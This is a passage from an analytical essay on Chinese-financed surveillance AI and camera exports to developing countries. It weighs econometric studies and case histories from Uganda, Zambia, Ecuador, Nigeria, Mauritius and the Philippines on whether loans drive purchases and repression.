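T is 1 if China sells the product to the country and 0 otherwise. A is 1 if the country is an autocracy or a weak democracy, which the researchers define as a score below 7 on the Polity scale, a standard rating of political institutions. S is 1 if the product is surveillance AI. The controls include the importer's income and its distance from China. b1 captures any general tendency to sell more to autocracies, and b2 accounts for AI deals being rarer than other advanced trade. b3 measures how much more likely an autocracy or weak democracy is to buy Chinese surveillance AI, beyond these two effects.

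The estimate of b3 is 0.222, or about 22 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.103, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 2 to 42 points. China's other advanced exports go to both groups of countries about equally. The same calculation for the United States gives −0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero.

One possible explanation is that American companies refused to sell to autocracies. Three of the 23 US companies in the data have announced restrictions on sales: IBM by type of regime, Microsoft to police departments and Google to all governments. But the earliest dates from 2018, and when Beraja and colleagues used only deals made before then, China still tilted toward autocracies (0.166, with a standard error of 0.099) and the United States clearly tilted toward mature democracies. The Chinese estimate is weaker than the main one and, in every variant, identical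 to three decimals to the estimate they report for the deals in Carnegie's list alone. Either the two samples contain the same Chinese customers or someone copied a column, so the two results may amount to a single check.

Mature democracies made more deals to import surveillance AI than autocracies and weak democracies did, averaging 18.2 each compared with 8.5. They also bought more often from the United States than from China, averaging 2.4 deals with the United States and 1.6 with China, while autocracies and weak democracies averaged 0.8 and 2.2.

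The data include only deals that somebody announced. Beraja and colleagues worried that American companies might keep quiet about selling to autocracies, so they repeated their comparisons between China and the rest of the world without the United States and got very similar results. That check does not account for silence among China's customers. A European city council with Chinese cameras may prefer not to advertise them, and if Chinese companies publicise sales to friendlier governments more freely, the tilt towards those governments would look larger than it is. The data also count a pilot at one airport and a national network as one deal each. Contract values are known for only about 5% of deals, with a median of $22.5 million for Chinese exports and $21.5 million for the rest.

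If those few values are typical, the median Chinese deal costs about a quarter as much as Burkina Faso's contract. Many governments could pay that out of an ordinary police budget, though some of the poorest could not. The deals that need a long concessional loan may well be large and in the minority. If so, the best-documented cases of financed surveillance would not represent the trade as a whole.

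### Buying in years of unrest

Regime type is only a rough sign that a government is disposed to misuse surveillance cameras, because an autocracy may buy them to catch car thieves. The timing of purchases is a better sign. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest with GDELT, a database of protests, threats, violence and similar events drawn from news reports, and examined in which years autocracies and weak democracies bought Chinese surveillance AI. They compared each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries do not affect the results.

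A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point increase in the chance of a deal in the same year. There was no sign of an increase two years before the unrest or in the two years after it. For smart-city deals, where the buyer is normally a government, the increase was 4 to 6 points. Mature democracies did not buy more in years of unrest, and the pattern did not appear in other advanced imports from China.

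Chinese arms sales followed a similar pattern, but Chinese investment and construction did not respond to unrest. If the camera exports had been part of a general increase in Chinese money to governments in trouble, construction should have risen too. Those governments seem to have been asking for tools of control in particular.

The speed of the response is also weak evidence against financing as the cause. Concessional loans are slow, and the one in Mauritius came about three years after Huawei's bid. A government that made a deal in the same year as the protests more likely paid from its own budget or was carrying out a plan that was already well advanced. This is an inference, because the data do not include how governments paid.

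Beraja and colleagues report no similar response to unrest in sales by US companies, but their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Their estimates for US sales in the year of unrest are positive in every version, but too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a substantial one. Governments facing protests may therefore buy from any company willing to sell to them.

The researchers also found that, among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw a larger fall in an index of election quality between 2005–07 and the end of the 2010s (−0.556, standard error 0.209). Imports from the United States went with a fall of about the same size, though the estimate was less certain. The relationship was smaller and less certain for smart-city deals alone (−0.206, standard error 0.240), even though those deals most closely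 match the police systems that worry people most. Of 21 non-democracies with above-median imports in years of unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, against 5 of 23 with below-median imports. If the six transitions had fallen at random among the 44 countries, the high-import group would have had one or none about 11% of the time.

Beraja and colleagues think the camera purchases and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control, and they do not claim that the cameras caused the decline. This is nearly enough for the misuse argument, because its second premise concerns the buyer's intentions. A government that buys face recognition during protests while its elections get worse has given some indication of those intentions.

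### Aid against regime type

If many governments already want these systems, the loans may matter less than they seem to. Autocracies might buy Chinese AI because China gives them more aid, and the cameras might suit the networks that Chinese aid has built. Beraja and colleagues tested this by including both Chinese aid and regime type in their equation for who buys. Each aid figure below is the change in the likelihood of importing Chinese surveillance AI, relative to other advanced goods, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in aid.

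| What Beraja and colleagues added | Effect of aid | Standard error | Regime tilt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 0.222 |
| All Chinese aid | 0.004 | 0.049 | 0.218 |
| Official development assistance | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.197 |
| Direct financing | 0.036 | 0.021 | 0.197 |
| Other official flows | −0.012 | 0.050 | 0.231 |

The total aid a country receives from China explains almost nothing about whether it buys Chinese surveillance AI, and accounting for aid hardly changes the tilt toward autocracies. This is the most direct evidence available that demand, rather than Chinese generosity, explains the pattern. It weakens the first premise of both arguments, that Chinese money brings the systems.

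But the finding of no effect is imprecise. The range that fits the data runs from about minus 9 to plus 10 percentage points, which doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Direct financing is the only category that comes close to a clear result, at 3.6 points with a likely range from zero to about 8. Beraja and colleagues describe the results for the different kinds of aid as similar, and the direct financing effect is small beside the 20 points for regime type, but this is the category whose name comes closest to the loans at issue here.

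The larger problem is that a country's aid total doesn't show whether a loan paid for its surveillance system. Suppose China lends one country $2 billion for a railway, and that country buys its cameras with cash. Another country gets only a $20 million loan, which pays for all its cameras. The data would show a surveillance deal in both countries but far more aid to the first, even though only the second used a loan to buy cameras. A camera loan is so small next to a loan for a dam or a port that it can hardly change a country's total. The table tests whether receiving more Chinese aid makes a government more likely to buy surveillance AI, and apparently it does not. It doesn't test whether a loan for a particular system led a government to buy that system.

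The loan and deal records also cover different years. The edition of AidData's records that Beraja and colleagues used stops with loans agreed in 2017, while their deals run to 2021, so the loans for Mauritius and Burkina Faso were agreed too late to be included. When a Chinese state bank lends to the supplier, as with Huawei's $10 billion in 2004, the money does not appear as aid to the importing country, so the sale will look like ordinary trade to a researcher.

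The equation's outcome variable is also coarse. It records only whether a country ever bought Chinese surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, so financing could have doubled the size of a network or brought it forward by five years without changing the recorded outcome.

Beraja and colleagues suggest that Beijing may implicitly subsidise AI exports to autocracies as foreign policy, but add that "our data do not allow us to directly test for this." A better test would compare individual tenders, using records of which bids came with a loan and what the ministry did when a loan fell through, but governments and banks rarely publish such records.

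So far, the regime tilt and the timing around protests support the misuse argument's second premise, that the buyers are disposed to misuse the systems. The same findings weaken its first premise, because a government that badly wants face recognition during a crisis will usually find a way to buy it. The case for blaming the lender is strongest for governments that want the system but cannot pay for it, mostly poor countries with large projects.

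The leverage argument is also weaker, although a government might accept conditions to get a system quickly.

### When the loans shrink

Chinese lending to Africa has fallen so far that it may provide a test of whether financing decides what governments buy. Engel, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted $182.28 billion in Chinese loans to African borrowers from 2000 to 2023 in *Relative Risk and the Rate of Return*, a Boston University study. The annual total peaked at $28.82 billion in 2016 and dropped sharply in 2020. In 2023, the last year in their series, it rose for the first time in seven years, to $4.61 billion, still less than a sixth of the peak.

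Information and communication technology received $15.67 billion over the period, or 8.6% of the total. The 2023 loans include $249 million for a broadband network in Angola and $148 million for a data network and e-government project in Uganda. Together these also make up 8.6% of the year's lending, so technology lending seems to have fallen at about the same rate as lending overall. Judging by their titles, neither loan is for police cameras, although cameras need a network to run on. More than half of the 2023 money went to African banks, partly to finance trade. Some of that will help African companies buy Chinese goods, but the link to Chinese suppliers is much looser than in a loan for one supplier's contract.

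If financing decides purchases, African governments should have bought far fewer surveillance systems after 2016, and especially after 2020. If they kept buying at the old rate, the loans were mostly a convenience. Beraja and colleagues' data on deals are of limited use here because they stop in 2021 and cover the worst of the pandemic, when governments put off many kinds of purchases.

Continued buying would still not show whether financing decides purchases, because of lock-in. A capital city that built its command centre with a Chinese loan in 2014 will probably pay for more cameras itself in 2024, partly because of the earlier loan. A drop in purchases would be ambiguous too, since the debts that made Chinese banks cautious have also squeezed borrowers' budgets. Governments that had no system before lending collapsed offer a clearer test. If they are now buying their first systems with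 their own money or on the supplier's credit, they did not need cheap state loans to buy them.

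## How financed surveillance systems have been used

The misuse argument also depends on how officials use the systems. The broadest evidence for Africa comes from *Smart city surveillance in Africa*. The Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, published it in March 2026 with the African Digital Rights Network, a group of about 50 activists, analysts and academics. Tony Roberts, a digital rights researcher, and Wairagala Wakabi, who runs the African internet policy group CIPESA, edited it.

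### Eleven countries in one study

Specialists wrote separate reports on eleven countries: Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They used public accounts and court records to look for cameras in public places that recognise faces or number plates. Chinese companies had supplied all eleven countries, as the South China Morning Post reported, and South Korean and Russian companies had supplied three each. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) includes the researchers' example of a typical deal, in which China Eximbank lends $250 million that the borrower must spend on Hikvision cameras and a command centre from Huawei or its Chinese rival ZTE.

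The researchers put total spending on AI surveillance at $2 billion or more, treating this as a minimum because there were no figures for Algeria and Rwanda and governments often keep surveillance spending secret. *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (Ozibo, 2026) lists the amounts for nine countries, which add up to $1.93 billion.

Some of the largest figures probably overstate spending on surveillance. The $456 million for Mauritius equals the value of the police force's two twenty-year leases, and most of that rent is not yet due. If payments began when the police signed in December 2017, they had reached about $170 million by the end of 2025. Nigeria's $470 million is the price of a 2010 contract, which the researchers count as spending on face and number-plate recognition. According to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential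 buyer’s credit*, the contract paid for a national police telephone network, video conferencing, databases and about 2,000 cameras. Ozibo lists 10,000 smart cameras beside the $470 million, but they match a purchase that Lagos State made in 2019, so the cost and the cameras seem to belong to different projects. Nigeria and Mauritius together account for 48% of the listed spending. Cost per camera ranges from under $10,000 in Egypt to $334,000 in Senegal, which suggests that the national figures cover very different things.

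The findings about law are firmer, because anyone can check them against the statutes. Almost none of the eleven countries had a dedicated law on public cameras, face recognition or AI, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), no government assessed the human rights risks before it installed its system. The researchers want judges to approve surveillance in advance and an independent body to oversee it. Bulelani Jili, an assistant professor at Georgetown University, cautioned that new laws could be dangerous, since governments often legitimise surveillance through legislation that criminalises ordinary citizens.

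The evidence of misuse is uneven. The institute's press release, *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (Inter Press Service, 2026), reports that government critics in Zimbabwe fear that the police use face recognition to target them. In Mozambique, the authorities put cameras in places where the political opposition is concentrated. That may be deliberate, but opposition parties often do best in cities, where police would also put cameras to catch thieves. CMS reports that the Kenyan authorities monitored activists during protests in 2024 and 2025 and that several were later kidnapped, but it does not specify whether the kidnappers found them through cameras, telephone records or informants.

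Wakabi goes further in an Inter Press Service interview, *African Governments Are Using "smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026), saying that authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe use face recognition to identify protesters and opposition leaders and keep monitoring them after the protests end. Fear of being identified by the police also keeps activists away from demonstrations, and it can do so even if nobody watches the recordings. Yosr Jouini, who wrote the Algerian report, made a similar point about Algeria, where street protests had recently helped to change the government. This fear is a real harm, but researchers can't easily tell how many people stayed at home because of a camera.

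The study has no comparison group, since all eleven governments had bought cameras. The study therefore cannot show how often such purchases lead to abuse, or what the same police forces would have done without the cameras.

The researchers found few prosecutions in court records that relied on the footage. They also found no fall in terrorism or serious crime that they could attribute to the systems, although most had been running for five to ten years. Prosecutions are an imperfect test, since a camera may deter a burglar or lead the police to someone who then confesses. Governments justified hundreds of millions of dollars of spending as crime prevention, but Wakabi knows of no compelling evidence from any of the eleven that it worked.

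### Who paid for six well-known systems

The researchers describe Chinese soft loans as the usual source of money, but this is not true of every cited case. The table covers six systems that often come up in this debate, three of them in countries where a soft loan is not certain.

| Country | Lender and loan | Main supplier | What became of the system | Evidence of use against critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
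| Uganda | Lender not established; cost $126 million to $189 million | Huawei | In use | Strong for protesters; disputed for phone hacking |
| Zambia | China Development Bank, $178.5 million, terms unknown; Citibank, $78.6 million | ZTE | Reportedly finished in 2022 | None for the cameras |
| Ecuador | China Development Bank, $240 million at 7.159% | CEIEC, Huawei | In use, with many broken cameras | Moderate |
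| Nigeria | China Eximbank, $399.5 million at 2.5% | ZTE | Idle, then vandalised | None |
| Mauritius | China Eximbank, $73.7 million at 2% | Huawei | In use after long delays | None; dispute over who holds the data |
| Philippines | China Eximbank, $275.9 million at 2% | CITCC, Huawei | Cancelled in 2022 | Never built |

The evidence of political use is strongest in Uganda and Ecuador. Nobody has shown that a concessional loan financed Uganda's system, and Ecuador paid close to a commercial rate. The three clearly concessional loans paid for a network that broke down, one that ran years late and one that the government cancelled. These cases give little support to the idea that cheap credit in particular leads to repression, though a loan at 7% can pay for cameras just as well as one at 2%. Six cases that became known because they were controversial also cannot establish a general rule.

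### Uganda and Zambia

The Edgelands Institute (2024) estimates that Uganda spent $126 million, while the 2026 study gives $189 million for 5,000 cameras. The gap may reflect later extensions. It is unclear whether a Chinese state bank lent any of the money, so Uganda is much better evidence about Huawei's cameras than about Chinese loans.

The police themselves have supplied the best evidence of how they use the system. In November 2020, the arrest of the opposition presidential candidate Bobi Wine set off protests in which dozens of people died. Quartz reported at the time that the police said camera footage, face recognition and number-plate readers had helped them find some of the more than 800 suspects they arrested. The authorities could use these tools to identify people in crowds that supported the candidate they had just detained, although some of those arrested may have looted or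 attacked others, which any police force would investigate.

Cameras are more useful to the police when footage can be matched to other records. ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, describes software that compares footage with identity registers, driving licences and telephone records. Uganda has records that could be used this way, since it requires people to register their SIM cards with biometric data linked to the national identity card, according to Biometric Update's *Fresh concerns over impact of Uganda’s expanding digital surveillance*. State surveillance continued to expand significantly in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Uganda* (2026). A Huawei camera system is therefore only part of the Ugandan police's surveillance capability, and a lender that put conditions only on the cameras would leave the rest unregulated.

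A more serious accusation is that Huawei employees helped governments spy on their opponents. In August 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei engineers got into Wine's encrypted messages after Ugandan officials had failed to do so and asked for help. It also reported that Huawei employees helped Zambia's government get into the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers who supported the opposition. Huawei called the allegations unfounded and said its employees had neither the contracts nor the ability to do such work. The newspaper found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew of or approved the help.

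Later writers have sometimes dropped the uncertainty. Kerley (2022), in *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities*, published by the National Endowment for Democracy, presents the technicians' help as an established finding, whereas CMS writes that it "reportedly" happened. The accusation rests on one newspaper's investigation, which drew largely on security officials, and no court or public inquiry has tested it. It is plausible, because engineers who maintain a police system work alongside people who might ask for a favour. If it is true, the abuse happened through the supplier's staff and did not involve cameras.

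In Zambia, the reported hacking of bloggers did not involve the financed safe city cameras, although people often conflate the two. ZTE, not Huawei, supplied the cameras. According to AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project*, work on the system was still at an early stage in June 2019, two months before the newspaper's report.

The Zambian project gives the best available evidence that financing can decide a purchase. The home affairs ministry signed a $210 million contract with ZTE for the cameras in January 2013, before it had the money to pay for them. Edgar Lungu, then the minister, had to cancel the contract in September after a public outcry and allegations of kickbacks to ruling party officials. A network of African parliamentarians against corruption complained that ZTE had not gone through a competition and that other bidders had offered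 lower prices. The government reopened the bid in April 2015, when Lungu was president, but the project only moved again after China Development Bank agreed in October 2016 to lend exactly 85% of the 2013 price.

Zambia had other possible lenders besides China, however. In March 2016, seven months before the Chinese loan, South Korea's export-import bank agreed to lend Zambia $41.5 million over 25 years for cameras in Lusaka, according to TXF's *Zambia eyes CCTV project after Kexim loan* (2016). Citibank's British branch added $78.6 million for the safe city project in 2017. The Chinese and British loans together exceed the contract price by $47 million, so either the project had grown or part of the money went elsewhere. A lender that insisted on safeguards in Lusaka would have had to compete with at least two others.

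By February 2022, AidData had found no sign that ZTE had finished the surveillance system in Zambia. China: Technosphere's *How China Built its Technosphere in Zambia* says it was completed that year and describes a national command centre in Lusaka. The 2026 study reports 1,600 smart cameras in the country, and its researchers question why Zambia needed them, since it has no serious terrorist threat. This is a reason to doubt the official purpose, but not evidence of abuse.

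### Ecuador's emergency network

Ecuador's ECU-911 began as a single emergency number for the police, ambulances and firefighters. After the country defaulted on its debts in 2008, commercial lenders mostly avoided it and Chinese banks took their place. The money for ECU-911 probably came from a $2 billion loan that China Development Bank made in 2011, according to AidData's *CDB provides $240 million loan to set up security service ECU 911*. The loan carried 7.159% interest over eight years. AidData puts its grant element at 9.8%, far below the 25% that once qualified a loan as aid. CEIEC, a Chinese state company that belongs to a defence group, built the system, and Huawei supplied many of the cameras. The system had about 4,300 cameras at first and more than 6,600 by 2021.

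The bank secured its loan with oil sales. Ecuador's state oil company had to sell at least 72,000 barrels a day to PetroChina, which paid into an account at the bank, and the balance had to stay at 130% of the repayment due each quarter. A lender that could get these terms could probably also have got a rule about who could watch the footage, but AidData's record of the deal doesn't mention one.

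In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the footage also went to Ecuador's domestic intelligence agency, which had a record of following and intimidating opponents of Rafael Correa, the president from 2007 to 2017. Autonomia Digital's *The Impact of China’s Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) adds that internal investigations found officials using the network to track opposition figures and journalists in real time. It does not name the investigations, so this claim is hard to check, but the two accounts agree on the main point. Ecuadorian officials denied that the cameras recognised faces, though technical reports found that the hardware could support facial recognition.

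Official figures show that crime fell by 11.8% between the network's launch and January 2018. Police reform and social programmes were under way at the same time, so the cameras' contribution is unknown. Violence rose sharply from 2020, when organised criminals used encrypted communications and ran their own surveillance.

By then the network was also wearing out. From 2022, more than 17% of its cameras stopped working and its servers approached their storage limits. US sanctions on CEIEC complicated repairs, and the company raised its maintenance charges and reduced its support. Ecuador could not easily hire another company to maintain the system because the software was closed.

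Ecuador eventually introduced safeguards itself. A 2026 regulation requires impact assessments, strict limits on how long officials may keep data, and human oversight of algorithmic decisions. Hundreds of Ecuadorian officials had trained in China between 2011 and 2025, in courses that, according to Autonomia Digital, taught a model of security built on social stability and centralised data. The new rules take the opposite approach, so the training did not determine how Ecuador would regulate the cameras. Autonomia Digital doubts that officials can fully apply the rules to a closed system designed for other purposes. For instance, enforcing a retention limit requires software that deletes old recordings, and Ecuador depends on its supplier to change the software.

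### Systems that failed, ran late or never started

Nigeria borrowed $399.5 million from China Eximbank in December 2010 to cover 85% of the price of ZTE's contract, and agreed to pay the remaining $70.5 million itself. *Nigeria Emerges as Africa's Largest Buyer of Smart City Surveillance Technology* (Onyeagoro, 2026) reports that several of the installed systems had gone offline or fallen into disrepair by 2013. AidData blames the cost of running and maintaining the network, followed by vandalism. Nigeria's state news agency reported that nearly all the camera equipment had been knocked down by cars or removed by people.

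Nigeria's parliament investigated the award of the contract in 2011, and a federal court ordered a corruption inquiry in 2014. In June 2020 President Muhammadu Buhari announced that the government had revived the system, but the *Nigerian Tribune*, in an article reprinted in Wuzupnigeria's *Chinese loans*, found that it had not. By the end of 2020 Nigeria had paid about $181 million in principal and interest and still owed $307 million.

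The cameras do not work, so the police can't use them to spy on opponents, and the third premise of the misuse argument, that the system adds to what a government could already do, fails here. The case does not support the leverage argument either, and the deal did not carry even a safety norm. Nigeria must repay the loan whether or not the cameras work, and the bank had paid out the full amount, so neither ZTE nor the bank had much financial reason to make sure the cameras were maintained.

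Nigerian police have since acquired working cameras by other routes. Lagos State began a safe city programme in 2016 that installed about 13,000 cameras, and in 2019 it added 10,000 more with face recognition. Oyo State bought equipment from Huawei and Hikvision. Nigeria still has no specific law on large-scale surveillance. These state systems are the first place to look for abuse in Nigeria today, and the 2010 loan explains little about them.

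The Mauritian project ran late. In January 2021, a year and a half after the planned completion date, smart cameras were working at 756 of 2,000 sites and the supplier had finished one of seven local command centres. AidData attributes the delay to several causes, including a decision to install steel poles and cameras whose serial numbers did not match the specifications. The 2026 study counts 4,143 smart cameras, so the project eventually reached its planned size. The police gained the ability to analyse video automatically. Their previous system recorded at too low a resolution for this, and officers had to go through the video by hand.

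Accounts conflict over who keeps the recordings. The government said the police held them, police officers testified in court that Mauritius Telecom did, and the company said they were at the Government Online Centre, a public body under the technology ministry. A citizen who wants to know who has watched a recording needs to know where it is. Published criticism of the project mostly concerns this kind of secrecy. *Is Digitalization Endangering Democracy in Mauritius* (Kasenally, 2022) describes the irregular way the government launched the project as a sign of wider democratic decline. This decline is a worrying setting for thousands of cameras, but it is not evidence that the police have used them against opponents.

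In the Philippines, the government planned about 12,000 cameras linked to a national command centre. In November 2018, the interior department signed a $396.8 million contract with CITCC, a Chinese state-owned construction company, and Huawei was to supply equipment. Ralph Recto, a senior senator, called for an investigation, citing allegations of hacking and espionage against Huawei. He also cited a clause in the 2019 budget bill that would bar spending on surveillance systems from suppliers that posed a serious risk to national security. Eduardo Año, the interior secretary, promised that only Filipinos would run the system, without Chinese advisers or technicians. He made the promise to calm fears of Chinese spying. It would have prevented abuse involving Chinese technicians, which the *Wall Street Journal* described in Uganda, but it would not have stopped Filipino officials from misusing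 the cameras.

The Philippine government signed the $275.9 million loan anyway in June 2021, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $257.9 million preferential buyer's credit*, whose title transposes two digits of the amount. The loan has the same interest rate, maturity and grace period as the Mauritius loan. The government had first applied for $337.3 million, or 85% of the contract, but the bank lent less because Davao and Makati, two of the eighteen planned local governments, had not signed up. BRI Monitor's *Philippines Country Report* (2024) describes the loan as development aid, but AidData classes it as other official finance, so a researcher who counts only aid might miss it.

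In May 2022 an interior undersecretary announced that the department had halted the project indefinitely because it lacked access to funds. By July the department had scrapped it, according to a government planning document cited in Radio Free Asia's *Duterte aide*. AidData could not establish whether the loan agreement was cancelled or suspended.

The senators may deserve some credit, because the loan left the Philippines to find about $121 million, and a legislature that controls the budget can withhold that share. But officials cited only money, and the loan went through more than two years after Recto's objections. The case does show that a signed concessional loan doesn't guarantee that a system will be built. The objections on record were about security, so any benefit to a Filipino journalist worried about the police would have been incidental.

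### Does the buyer decide?

DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) criticises research for concentrating on China's ambitions and neglecting local reasons for buying. Iginio Gagliardone, a media scholar, had already argued in *China, Africa, and the Future of the Internet* (2019) that Chinese companies and banks mostly helped African governments carry out their own plans. Similar support therefore produced different results in Ethiopia, where the state kept a monopoly on telecommunications, and in Kenya, where private companies competed.

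If this is right, recipients' wishes should shape how a system is designed, its use should change with the recipient's politics, and countries should use the same supplier's equipment for different purposes.

Ecuador fits fairly well with the argument that the buyer decides how a surveillance system is used. *Cooperation Between Ecuador and China in Security Technologies*, which draws on interviews with people closely involved with ECU-911, concludes that Ecuadorian authorities led the design and adapted Chinese technology to local needs. It also concludes that the foreign policy of successive governments shaped the network's construction and decay. The interviews may exaggerate local control, because officials who planned a national system have a reason to stress their own part in it. The political monitoring under Correa also looks like an Ecuadorian choice, since the intelligence agency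 was already following opponents. The argument works less well for the later years. Ecuador wrote its own rules in 2026 but may be unable to apply them, because the supplier controls the software.

Mauritius is a harder case for Gagliardone's argument because the plan began with an unsolicited bid from Huawei, although faults in the police's existing cameras gave them a reason to accept. The way the system has been used supports the argument better. Murday (2025), in *BRI and Human Security*, compares Mauritius with Uganda, where Huawei also built the system, and notes that the company has sold safe-city systems to both democracies and non-democracies. Ugandan police used theirs to find protesters, whereas the known disputes in Mauritius concern contracts and custody of data. The Mauritian government once proposed routing social media traffic through its own servers, and observers think pressure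 from local and international campaigners was decisive in stopping it. Campaigners in Uganda have far less freedom to apply such pressure.

Jili (2026) writes in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* that most governments want to mix American and Chinese technology to suit their own needs. Ecuador now does this, using newer security technology from the United States and Israel alongside its Chinese cameras.

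If buyers largely decide how they use a system, a clause asking the police in Kampala to behave well would have changed little. A lender would then have to rely on which buyers it chooses and how the product is designed.

### Deals in 2026 and other ways to pay

Governments are still buying surveillance systems. ADF magazine reports that Guinea agreed to a $56 million deal on 13 March 2026, one day after the Institute of Development Studies published its warnings. The China-Global South Project reports that Cameroon began in 2014 with 70 Huawei cameras in six places and, by some accounts, hopes to reach 24,000. Cameroon has borrowed to pay for the expansion. It fits the lock-in pattern because it already had a supplier and a network to extend. Guinea's deal could be more informative if this is its first such system and it is paying from its own budget.

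A government may be able to get surveillance technology without paying money for it. The Edgelands Institute describes an arrangement in which the Chinese company Cloudwalk would provide surveillance technology to Zimbabwe in exchange for images of Zimbabweans' faces, which it would use to train its recognition software. Such a deal has no lender to set conditions, and the burden falls on the people whose images are traded.

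## Whether the systems increase repression

The third premise of the misuse argument is that the systems add to what a government could already do. Ugandan police credited cameras with helping them find some of the people they arrested after the 2020 protests, but they might have found many of the same people through informants or telephone records. Testing the premise means estimating how many arrests, blocked websites or abandoned protests there would have been without the equipment. One country's record isn't enough to do this, so researchers have tried comparing many countries, or many cities within one country.

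### The selection problem

Suppose that 100 autocracies each arrest 10 people a year for political reasons. Then 40 of them decide on a crackdown, which raises their arrests to 50 whether or not they have cameras. Of those 40 governments, 30 buy a surveillance system. So do 10 of the other 60. In this example the systems have no effect on arrests at all, and yet

```
buyers:      (30 x 50 + 10 x 10) / 40 = 40 arrests each
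non-buyers:  (10 x 50 + 50 x 10) / 60 = 17 arrests each
```

A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that the systems caused 23 extra arrests per country. Comparing the change in each group's arrests would give the same result, because every government made 10 arrests the year before. Buyers' arrests rise by 30 and non-buyers' by 7, a difference of 23. The true effect is zero, but a researcher would find that only by comparing governments with the same intentions. That comparison is difficult because governments rarely announce that they are about to crack down.

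Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies buy more surveillance AI in years of unrest, which makes it hard to tell whether the systems themselves increase repression.

### Building a country that never received the equipment

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, by the University of Southern California political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter (*Perspectives on Politics*, January 2025), is the most ambitious attempt to get around this. It uses AidData's records of Chinese development finance, which list 153 Huawei projects worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Carter and Carter count a country as a recipient from the first year it receives a transfer above a threshold. They tried five thresholds, from $250,000, which 40 countries reached, to $10 million, which 19 reached.

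Carter and Carter estimated how heavily each recipient government would have filtered the internet without the transfer of Huawei equipment. They used a generalised synthetic control, which first finds patterns of change in filtering that many countries shared, relying mainly on countries that received nothing. For a country that received its first large transfer in 2012, the method measures how closely its filtering followed each pattern before 2012. It then uses the patterns to estimate filtering from 2012 onwards without the transfer, adjusting for income, protests, coup attempts and electricity supply. The estimated effect is the gap between actual filtering and this estimate, averaged over recipients and years. They required at least five years of data before a transfer and analysed autocracies and democracies separately.

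This accounts for governments that were already becoming more repressive, since the artificial country continues on the same path. It doesn't account for the invented example above, where the government decided to crack down when it made the purchase, so the decision left no trace in earlier years.

Selection may be milder for Huawei transfers than for face recognition. Carter and Carter found that populous countries, poor countries and recipients of Chinese aid were more likely to get the transfers, but autocracies were not once they controlled for these differences.

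### What they found

Carter and Carter measured repression with scores from V-Dem, a research project that asks country experts standard questions every year. The scores cover how often a government blocks political websites and shuts down the internet, how thoroughly it monitors politics on social media, and how likely it is to arrest someone for a political post. Higher scores mean more repression. The table gives the estimated effect of a transfer of at least $1 million, with standard errors in brackets. The last column uses a simpler method, difference-in-differences, which compares changes in recipients with changes elsewhere.

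| Outcome | Autocracies | Democracies | Autocracies, simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) | 0.262 (0.070) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) | 0.283 (0.063) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) | 0.041 (0.064) |
| Arrests for political content | 0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) | 0.133 (0.066) |

The estimated effect on filtering, 0.399, is about 18% of the gap between the average autocracy (0.94) and the average democracy (−1.28). The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.58. Carter and Carter put the increases in filtering, shutdowns and monitoring at 20% to 25% of the gap between the two kinds of regime, and the increase in arrests at about 10%. The effects take a year or two to appear and then hold steady or grow. Ten years after the transfer, the rise in shutdowns had reached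 about 35% of the gap. They found no clear or consistent effect in democracies.

Larger transfers were mostly associated with larger effects, as one would expect if the equipment were responsible. Raising the threshold from $250,000 to $10 million increased the estimate for filtering in autocracies from 0.279 to 0.481, and for shutdowns from 0.317 to 0.473. But the estimate for arrests fell from 0.194 to 0.131, and at $10 million it was no longer distinguishable from zero. None of these changes is precise, because so few countries were above the highest threshold.

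### Checks that hold and checks that don't

Carter and Carter's *Online Appendix* (2024) reports many further tests and generally describes the results as unchanged. That is mostly fair for filtering and shutdowns, where the results hold under the simpler method, other ways of classifying regimes and longer histories before the transfer. In an ordinary regression of repression on the size of a country's transfers the year before, only the result for shutdowns is significant at the 5% level among autocracies (0.008, standard error 0.004). But that regression measures repression only one year after the transfers, before much of the effect has had time to appear, so it is only slight evidence against the main result.

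The evidence of an effect on social media monitoring, the outcome closest to surveillance, is much weaker. In autocracies, the effect disappears with the simpler method, and it fell from 0.395 to 0.174 when Carter and Carter required six years of history instead of five. They put effects in democracies at only about 3% of the distance between regimes. That fits filtering but not monitoring, where the estimate of 0.203 is about 11% of the distance in 2000. The monitoring estimates for autocracies and democracies differ by 0.19, with a standard error of about 0.21, so they don't establish a difference between regimes.

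The contrast between democracies and autocracies can reverse when democracy is defined differently. Carter and Carter count a country as a democracy if it scores at least 0.42 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy. When they lowered the threshold to 0.33, so that borderline regimes counted as democracies, the effect on monitoring was 0.394 in democracies and 0.210 in autocracies. The effect was also larger in democracies under two other standard classifications. Borderline regimes seem to have increased monitoring at least as much as outright autocracies did.

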